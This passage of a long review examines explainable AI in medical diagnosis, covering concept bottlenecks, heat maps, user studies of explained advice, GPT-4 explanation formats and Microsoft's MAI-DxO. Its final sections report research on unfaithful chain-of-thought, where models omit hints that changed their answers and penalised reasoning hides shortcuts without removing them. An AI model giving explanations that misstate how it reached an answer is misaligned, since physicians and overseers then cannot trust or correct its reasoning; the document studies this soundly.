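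The concept scores in that study were also poor. They explained at most 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings, and almost none for some concepts, such as calcification. A high score for spiculation (a spiky edge, which suggests cancer) would be only loosely related to the spikiness a radiologist can see.

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) describes a model that finds its own concepts without labels from clinicians and groups them into scales that each separate some diagnoses from others. The contributions of the scales add up exactly to the model's score for each diagnosis. A second model, trained on medical images and text, suggests names for the two ends of each scale. The diagnostic model matched the best published specialised models on skin lesions and blood cells, outperformed them on bone marrow cells, and scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower in AUC on chest X-rays.

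One of the scales for chest X-rays followed the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which reflects the procedure rather than the disease. Radiologists would probably not have listed it as a concept, so a conventional bottleneck could have hidden this shortcut inside another concept. The names are the weak point because no clinician has to approve them, although Huang and colleagues keep a name only if it also fits images that they did not use to choose it. *AnyBottle* (2026), which also names concepts automatically, recommends human review before anyone uses them for important decisions. It also warns that a bottleneck trained to imitate an opaque model can copy that model's shortcuts.

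### What shared concepts let a clinician check

These systems use a clinician's concepts but don't work through the same steps she would. She can't follow how a network recognised a bone spur, and in the retinal system she also can't follow how the map led to the referral. MYCIN could trace a conclusion back to an answer the physician had typed in, but with a concept bottleneck, she can trace it back only to the concept score.

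For many findings this is enough. A radiologist can check a colleague's report of a bone spur by looking at the X-ray, without knowing how the colleague spotted it, and she can check a network's report the same way. Shared concepts also help her find the source of a disagreement. If the tissue map looks right but the referral looks wrong, the fault is in either the referral network or her own judgement, so she doesn't need to search the scan again.

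A clinician's corrections will sometimes be wrong. Even with the scans, notes and photographs, the eight Moorfields clinicians all agreed on the referral in only 63.5% of cases, and they may well disagree about individual findings too. A correction helps only if the clinician is more accurate than the network on that finding. This is likely when an obvious flaw in the image has caused the network's error. When the finding is a faint change in texture that she can barely see, she has little basis for overruling the score, and the finding's familiar name may make it seem easier to check than it is.

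## Experiments with explained advice on skin disease and chest X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested corrections to their knee model without any radiologists. To find out whether an explanation improves clinicians' decisions, researchers have to give them both right and wrong advice and count the errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, using photographs of skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and the results in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint.

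### Four kinds of advice about skin

Each lay person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each physician looked at 12 photographs that could show any of 34 skin diseases, and typed in the three most likely diagnoses in order. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI system was right about 10 of the 12 for lay people and about 9.5 of the 12, on average, for physicians.

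The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of advice. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Another saw the diagnosis with a heat map, and a third saw it with three similar photographs of the disease the AI had named. The last group read a short list of reasons from GPT-4V, a separate language model that accepts images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the AI's diagnosis and prompted it to explain that diagnosis, so its reasons supported wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

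Advice raised the lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In every row, the loss is 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. This is roughly what would happen if the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Explanations that helped people check the advice would have increased the gain and reduced the loss.

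Text came out best overall because the AI was usually right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people react as they did here, the average change with text is

13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.61. If the AI were right half the time, a prediction explained in text would lower lay people's performance by 3.9 points, and a prediction alone would lower it by 3.0.

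The text more often applied real criteria to ambiguous features than invented signs of disease, which was rare. In one case the AI called an irregular but benign mole a melanoma, and the text said that its two halves did not match. Benign moles can be lopsided too, so a lay person who checked the photograph could easily have found this convincing. When the AI was right, lay people trusted text that dermatologists had rated poor more than they trusted poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs.

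### How resilient the physicians were

Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. Predictions without an explanation helped most (25.8 points) and those with a text explanation helped least (17.7), but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

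Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they compare it with what they already know. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu adds that a less experienced person can treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. This account is plausible, but the physicians' results support it only weakly. The physicians were right about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have had the same score.

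The physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. They therefore put the right diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases the AI got right. Their accuracy reached about 60% when all three of their diagnoses counted. Some caution would have been sensible in a clinic, because the researchers had picked photographs that suited the AI. In ordinary testing, its accuracy averaged 48% across the four main diseases.

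A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more. But the study's main measure of deference counts people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each such photograph would get both of two wrong 78% of the time, even without following the AI. The measure therefore partly reflects a lack of skill, which also weakens the finding that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice.

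Text clearly helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text. This could help patients even if physicians make no more correct diagnoses themselves, because a physician who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Boxes and typical examples on chest X-rays

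A 2022 chest X-ray experiment compared two kinds of explanation, but no group saw a prediction alone. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Others saw a global or prototype explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. Radiologists had prepared all the explanations by hand.

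When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, which was not a significant difference. Physicians also spent about four seconds less per case with boxes. They agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right, but did not rate boxes as significantly more useful.

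Results for individual X-rays suggest when a box helps. One patient had a broken rib, which is easy to miss but fairly quick to confirm once pointed out. Among physicians who received correct advice, 64% of those who saw a box diagnosed the break, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. Another X-ray was normal, but some physicians received AI advice diagnosing pneumonia. Of these, only 6 of the 28 who saw a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw a typical example, even though a box around healthy lung should have made the mistake easier to see. The groups were small, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the box helped physicians reject the advice.

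The AI's stated confidence also mattered. When the advice was right, radiologists benefited more from boxes than from typical examples only if the AI reported low confidence, while the other physicians did so only if it reported high confidence. Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully at uncertain advice, while the others were more easily persuaded by confident advice.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested advice from deliberately biased models in a randomised trial that used written cases of hospital patients. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, list it among the trials in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and explanations had no effect on performance. Explanations should have been valuable in this trial, because they could reveal that a model was relying on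 something irrelevant.

### Melanoma explained in dermatologists' terms

A system that gives reasons in a specialist's own terms might do better, because the specialist can look for the features it names. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a system that distinguishes melanomas from moles and explains its decisions much as dermatologists do. Dermatologists trusted it more than an ordinary AI system and were more confident in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding that the type of explanation did not significantly affect final accuracy.

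The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a difference. Seventy-six dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain advice and 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of moles they correctly cleared. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is probably real, but it amounts to about one more correct diagnosis in 36, and an average can't show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong advice.

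The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements to measure mental effort. The dermatologists' gaze stopped more often when lesions were complex and when they disagreed with the AI. This extra effort is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that they settled the disagreements correctly.

### Adding more explanation for breast ultrasound

If an explanation helps, a more detailed one might help more. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without help and then ten at each of four stages:

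1. The AI's diagnosis alone.
2. The diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes.
3. The same information with the tumour's estimated location.
4. The location divided into areas of high and low confidence.

The AI was 81% accurate. Ud Din and colleagues report that, compared with showing the diagnosis alone, the more detailed stages of explanation lowered diagnostic accuracy, made the advice harder to understand and had no significant effect on trust.

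All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order and had already read 40 images by the last one, so tiredness or boredom could account for some of the decline. The interface may also have encouraged agreement. Clinicians rated how far they agreed with the AI, and only those who disagreed had to enter their own diagnosis, so accepting the advice was less work.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied the effect of the AI's confidence scores, again with 28 clinicians. High scores increased trust but led to overreliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made clinicians slower and less likely to agree with the AI. A confidence score can help a clinician decide where to spend her time, but only if the AI is more accurate when its score is higher.

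### Whether heat maps are faithful

Most of these explanations depend on showing the clinician where to look, and the most common tool for that is Grad-CAM, which produced the heat maps in the skin study. The last layers of an image network contain a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For each grid *A*ₖ, Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase in its values would raise the score for the diagnosis. The average is that grid's weight, *w*ₖ. The map is then

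max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

which adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values. Software stretches the result over the photograph. The grids are often only 7 by 7, so each cell covers about 2% of the picture. This is enough to show that the network responded to a mole and not to a ruler beside it, but usually too coarse to show which part of the mole's border mattered.

Researchers can test whether a heat map is faithful without asking a clinician. They can cover the highlighted area with a grey patch and run the model again. The score should fall further than when they cover another area of the same size, although the patch could confuse the model simply because it is unusual. They can also replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

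A third test is to alter the image slightly and see whether the map changes. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that saliency maps, which mark the individual pixels that most affect the score, are often noisy and can change substantially after small alterations. It adds that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. If two photographs look the same to a dermatologist and get the same diagnosis but very different maps, she has little reason to treat either map as the explanation.

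Clinicians' complaints about heat maps are harder to interpret. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists gave low ratings to several kinds of heat map for prostate MRI, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. The maps might have misrepresented what the model was using, or they might have correctly shown that it was using the wrong part of the image.

Even a perfectly faithful map would only show a physician where to look, and she would still have to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had drawn the boxes carefully, but physicians who received wrong advice were still right less than a quarter of the time.

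### Checking an answer against working it out afresh

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* offers a reason why so many explanations fail. It argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together only if it lets the person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For example, finding a route through a maze may take minutes, but checking a proposed one takes seconds.

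Suppose a physician needs *s* minutes to solve a case herself and *c* minutes to check the AI's answer, and the AI is right with probability *p*. If she checks first and solves the case only when the check fails, she spends on average

*c* + (1 − *p*)*s*

This is less than *s* only if *c* is less than *ps*. If the AI is right 75% of the time and a case takes her four minutes, a check has to take less than three minutes. The calculation assumes that her check catches every error, which favors the explanation.

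The broken rib fits this account because looking at one marked rib is faster than searching a whole chest X-ray for a thin line. The skin photographs fit it too. Checking whether a rash is eczema means comparing it with the other diseases it could be, which is most of the work of diagnosing it. None of the explanations given with the skin photographs improved physicians' accuracy more than the prediction alone did.

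Advice that nothing is wrong is especially hard to verify, because physicians have to search the whole image themselves, which the AI was supposed to do for them. In the chest X-ray experiment, one patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the AI wrongly called that X-ray normal, 38 of 48 physicians failed to diagnose the hernia.

The box around healthy lung is harder to explain. Most physicians accepted the pneumonia diagnosis, even though the box should have been easy to check. Perhaps a faint shadow is difficult to rule out, or perhaps they didn't really check. Fok and Weld say only that easy verification is necessary, so this doesn't refute them, but it does mean designers can't assume people will verify an answer just because they could.

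Explanations can also help in ways unrelated to verification. Lay people in the skin study became more accurate because they deferred to an AI that was better than they were. Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The table compares people's accuracy after advice with the accuracy of the AI they used. The chest X-ray figures combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

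| People and advice | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, skin photographs | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Physicians, skin photographs (first diagnosis) | about 33% | about 79% |
| Physicians, chest X-rays with boxes | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| Physicians, chest X-rays with typical examples | 70.7% | 75.2% |

Only the physicians with boxes did as well as the AI, and their lead of 0.4 points is far too small to count as complementary performance. In all these experiments, the researchers set the AI's accuracy by choosing the cases or the advice, so the gap between the same people and a real system could be quite different.

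### How often explanations help

The two 2026 reviews give different impressions. Jackson and colleagues considered only studies with at least 30 clinicians or other health professionals. Thirteen of these measured whether explanations affected how well participants performed with AI advice. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging.

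Ud Din and colleagues are more positive about medical imaging. Of 34 studies that directly measured effects on decisions, they classify 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. But their count includes studies that compared explained advice with no AI. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when heat maps were added. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions. When the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

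Their review also included very small studies, with a median of ten clinicians. Jackson and colleagues' figures are therefore a better guide to what an explanation adds, and they show a benefit in fewer than half of the studies. Neither review provides much evidence about ordinary practice. Only two of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in an emergency department where 45 physicians received AI predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays while treating patients. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

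Examples may work better than other kinds of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found that they had the most consistent benefits, including similar past cases and altered images that would flip the diagnosis. In one study of 16 clinicians, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. However, the strongest study of altered images tested 118 non-experts. In the skin study, similar photographs also made lay people more vulnerable to wrong advice than the bare prediction did.

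### Order, expertise and disagreement

In the skin study, half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered the photograph with the answer hidden. Xu and colleagues recommend asking for the person's own judgment first. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who read text. The difference for lay people was not significant after adjusting for other factors, and both figures rely on the flawed measure of deference. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

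Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians in that study performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. The better order probably depends on the clinician's role. If the AI is much more accurate than she is, diagnosing first takes time and may make her reluctant to change her mind. But if her job is to catch the AI's mistakes, diagnosing first is valuable because the AI hasn't influenced her. Doing this for every case would use up the time that quickly checking the AI's advice might have saved, so a hospital could reserve it for cases where a mistake would be serious.

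Expertise had no consistent effect on how much people gained from AI. In Jackson and colleagues' review, AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Experts often accepted less advice, whether it was good or bad. A family doctor looking at an unfamiliar rash may need reasons to take the AI's advice seriously, while a lay person with a mole may need a clear warning that the AI could be wrong.

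Designers could also save detailed explanations for disagreements. Xu and colleagues suggest giving a clinician a short reason in routine cases, and showing her similar cases or conflicting features when her first diagnosis differs from the AI's. The system therefore needs her diagnosis before it shows its own. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a related idea from the study, in which the clinician gives a hypothesis and the AI suggests other conditions to consider.

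An explanation can also present the case for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and the match between trust and reliability in a study of ten clinicians. In the skin study, GPT-4V was asked for only one side. A dermatologist would also want to know what counts against melanoma, such as the mole's even colour, because she could check that on the photograph too.

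## Language models that explain a diagnosis in words

In the skin study, GPT-4V wrote reasons for a diagnosis that another system had made. A language model can also make the diagnosis itself and give its reasons in the same reply, and the physician can then argue with it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for such replies from GPT-4 in a study of 101 American radiologists.

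### Three formats for radiologists

Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. The first group worked without AI. The second saw GPT-4's answer to a plain request for a diagnosis, with little or no explanation. The third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The fourth saw a chain of thought, in which GPT-4 explained its diagnosis step by step.

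The ranked list helped physicians least, even though they routinely draw up such lists and it was therefore the format closest to their own way of working.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own answers right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice), 80% (anywhere in the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% (first choice) |
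| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. But GPT-4 by itself was more accurate than any of the four groups.

Spitzer and colleagues think the written steps helped radiologists spot errors in the advice. The last column of the table supports this only when the steps are compared with the list, because radiologists who read the steps followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis.

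The list did badly on this measure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right, and the radiologists only had to choose it over the first.

### How much comes from GPT-4 being right more often

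The three groups with AI differed in the advice they got as well as in how GPT-4 explained it. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. When it gave a list, its first choice was right in only 13.

Radiologists followed right advice about nine times in ten, so one more right answer in 20 cases could raise their accuracy by roughly 4.5 points at most, minus whatever they would have got right anyway. That could be more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis. Three more right answers could add as much as 13.5 points, more than the whole advantage over the list, although a right answer further down the list would have made up some of the difference.

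Spitzer and colleagues ran several analyses to deal with this and other differences between the groups, and the results don't all agree.

- **Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills.** The gain from step-by-step reasoning over no AI rose to 15.1 points. The paper gives its advantage over the plain diagnosis as 7.0 points and over the list as 3.9, neither of them significant. But it also prints the 7.0, with the same margin of error, for a comparison with the group that had no AI. The 7.0 and 3.9 are probably the other two formats' gains over no AI, since they resemble the original 5.0 and 2.5. If so, the real advantages were about 8 and 11 points.
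- **Adjusting for time and length.** When the researchers allowed for how long the radiologists took and how much they and GPT-4 wrote, the advantage over the plain diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may go too far. The step-by-step replies averaged 189 words and the plain ones 63, and the extra words are the explanation.
- **Adjusting for whether GPT-4 was right.** Step-by-step reasoning still came out significantly ahead. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times those with a plain diagnosis and 2.8 times those with the list. However, the paper normally counts the list as right if any of its five entries is right. If this analysis does the same, it hasn't corrected for the list's weaker first choices.
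- **Keeping only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.** The advantage disappeared. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a plain diagnosis. The percentages imply that only eight cases remained. They were easy ones, which radiologists without AI got right 77.6% of the time, so there was little room for any format to stand out.

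The gain over having no AI is fairly solid. The gain over the plain diagnosis is much less certain, and I would not be surprised if most of it came from more accurate diagnoses. A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnosis for each case in advance and vary only the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues deliberately didn't do this, because a hospital that changes the prompt gets both effects at once. A hospital choosing a prompt needs to know the combined effect.

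Newer models may still be weak at listing possible diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possibilities.

A smaller experiment found that the format of the AI's explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases each, with the AI's reasons shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and took longest with flowcharts. But they chose from only three diagnoses and were right more than 95% of the time on average, so no format could have improved their accuracy much.

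### Putting the clinician's opinion beside the AI's

The radiologists in Spitzer's study could read GPT-4's reasons but not reply to them. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is probably the fullest test so far of discussing a case with an AI system. Seventy clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The AI analysed each case, then wrote a synthesis of its own assessment and the clinician's. The synthesis listed each candidate diagnosis with the evidence for and against it, and showed whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed it. The clinician could then ask questions or object.

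One group of clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and then pasted their answers into the AI system for a second opinion.

Two physicians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the diagnoses were right.

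Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%. The comparison figure of 75% is the second-opinion group's score before consulting the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the abstract's figure of 90% appears to be the median. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial found no complementary performance.

The 3-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. This may be only because they adopted more of the AI's answers, which were usually good. After the second-opinion group consulted the AI, their marks for these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

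It is unclear how much the discussion itself contributed. Fourteen of the 43 clinicians in the second-opinion group typed nothing beyond the case and their answers, and all 14 still changed something after reading the AI's output. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians using ordinary GPT-4 did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues credit the difference to their collaborative design. That is plausible, but they had no group using ordinary GPT-4, and only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

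Some clinicians did argue with the system, and one was able to correct it because the case included the patient's temperature. The AI had written that the patient had a fever, and the clinician objected that the case included no fever. The AI then agreed that the recorded temperature, 99.6°F (37.6°C), was technically not a fever.

The AI's opinion was not fully independent of the clinician's, even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore the clinician's answers while forming its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, compared with 3% in the other group. A clinician who types "pneumonia" and then finds pneumonia on the AI's list may feel reassured, even though the AI is partly repeating the clinician's own answer. One fix would be to have the AI write its analysis before it receives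 the clinician's. The AI also failed to follow its instructions in 10% of the second-opinion cases and left out the synthesis.

### A simulated panel of doctors

Written cases like these give the reader all the findings at once. A physician has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and Microsoft's system MAI-DxO also makes these decisions. A study of the system appeared in *Science* in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On more than 300 very hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and general physicians 36%, according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026).

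*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the system works. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never did, this second model invents a result that fits the case.

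MAI-DxO imitates a panel of five doctors, all played by one language model:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and revises them after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do.
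- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The first two jobs are close to what Pathfinder did in the 1980s, and Eric Horvitz worked on both systems. Pathfinder calculated its probabilities from numbers an expert supplied, whereas Dr. Hypothesis is a role that a language model plays in text.

In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 considered poisons available in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it. The total cost was $795.

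The results across all 304 cases in the 2025 version are less dramatic.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another to choose the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 physicians (56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |

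With the panel, o3 correctly diagnosed about ten more of the 304 cases, which was not a significant gain. o3 was already far ahead of physicians without the panel, so the human-like structure explains very little of its lead. Running several panels did produce a significant gain, but this also gives the model several attempts at each case, which might help even without simulated doctors.

Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, with weaker models gaining more. The gain was significant for every model tested except o3 and o4-mini. Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel stops weaker models from settling on a diagnosis too early or overlooking rare diseases.

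Even there, it's unclear whether the gain came from acting like a group of doctors. The models without the panel had a short prompt with little beyond instructions for asking questions and ordering tests. The panel added advice to keep a list of possible diagnoses, look for contradictions and avoid waste. A single prompt with the same advice and no characters might do as well. Removing one doctor at a time would show which roles matter. Dr. Stewardship probably contributed to the large savings on tests, but a plain instruction to save money might also have reduced spending.

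In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report on the 2026 version, Сизов (2026) also says that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, that the panel added to it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. Begeek adds that the panel's benefit was limited in emergency cases.

The comparison with physicians also favors the AI more than it appears to. The doctors were generalists working alone, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. They couldn't use search engines in the 2025 version, in case they found the published answers, but they had reference materials in the 2026 version. None of the 304 cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in someone who is healthy.

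The panel might be useful to a physician who has to check its advice, even if it adds little accuracy. She could discuss the list of candidate diagnoses, the purpose of each test and the objections to the leading diagnosis with a colleague. But the study compared the system with physicians and did not give physicians the system's reasoning to check. Begeek reports that Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, comparing its recommendations with those of doctors.

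### Why written reasoning can be unfaithful

A language model writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. The network chooses each word by running a large calculation, which the reader does not see, on everything in the conversation so far. Steps written before the answer become part of the input for the answer, so they can help produce it, much as a written subtotal helps someone add a long column of figures. But the network's internal calculation may also favour an answer before any steps are written, and the steps may then merely lead up to that answer.

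Steps that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Spitzer and colleagues print one of their step-by-step replies, about a 59-year-old woman who had tumours in her liver and elsewhere and a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years. GPT-4 first gave the right diagnosis, a melanoma that had spread from the eye, and then listed its reasons. Those reasons are a post hoc explanation, even though the same model wrote them in the same reply.

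Training does little to prevent this. Models learn to explain from human writing, in which a diagnosis usually comes with textbook reasons, and developers then reward the replies that people rate highly. Raters can't see the model's internal calculation, so they can only reward an explanation for sounding right. This may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding numbers by carrying digits when it had used a different method.

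Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a cue that might sway its answer. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and diagnoses a blood clot. The researchers add a note that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, and ask again. If the answer changes to pneumonia, the note caused the change. A faithful explanation would mention the note, while an unfaithful one might cite only the fever and cough, which were already in the record when the model diagnosed a clot.

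In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models general exam questions with hints to the answer. Among the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

In medicine, Bolla and colleagues ran the reverse test. When they removed a finding that the model had cited, its answer usually stayed the same. Everett's trial also contains something like a hidden-cue test, since the clinician's own diagnoses changed the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent. We can't tell from the overlap between the lists whether the AI mentioned this influence in its written reasons.

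Penalising a model for what it writes is a risky remedy. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the model mention them less often, but this did not show that it took fewer shortcuts.

### What a physician can check in the text

Even when an explanation is unfaithful, a physician can check its claims about the patient and about medicine. In the eye case, GPT-4 listed "Pathological Confirmation" among its reasons. Surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, but the case includes no laboratory result, so nothing had been confirmed. A radiologist who notices this can cross out that reason and ask whether the others are enough. The mass in the eye and the spread to the liver are in the record, and both fit a melanoma. She can soundly conclude that they support the diagnosis, whether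 or not they led GPT-4 to it.

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter, Ashoo (2026) writes that the physician has to check that the sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits this patient. Looking up a citation is quick, but checking the conclusion may mean rebuilding the whole argument. Developers can train models to write solutions that people find easier to follow, which may speed up checking but doesn't make the text faithful.

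Physicians also miss errors they could in principle find. Ashoo describes a study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. He also cites a randomised trial of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training about AI. Those who received advice containing errors scored 76%, compared with 90% in the control group.

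The physician can't learn from the text why the model gave its answer. The melanoma diagnosis might have come from the scan, from the word "blind", or from a suspicion she had typed herself. If it came from her suspicion, it is no evidence that she was right, however good the reasons look. If it came from the word "blind", the model might miss the same tumour in a patient with no history of blindness.

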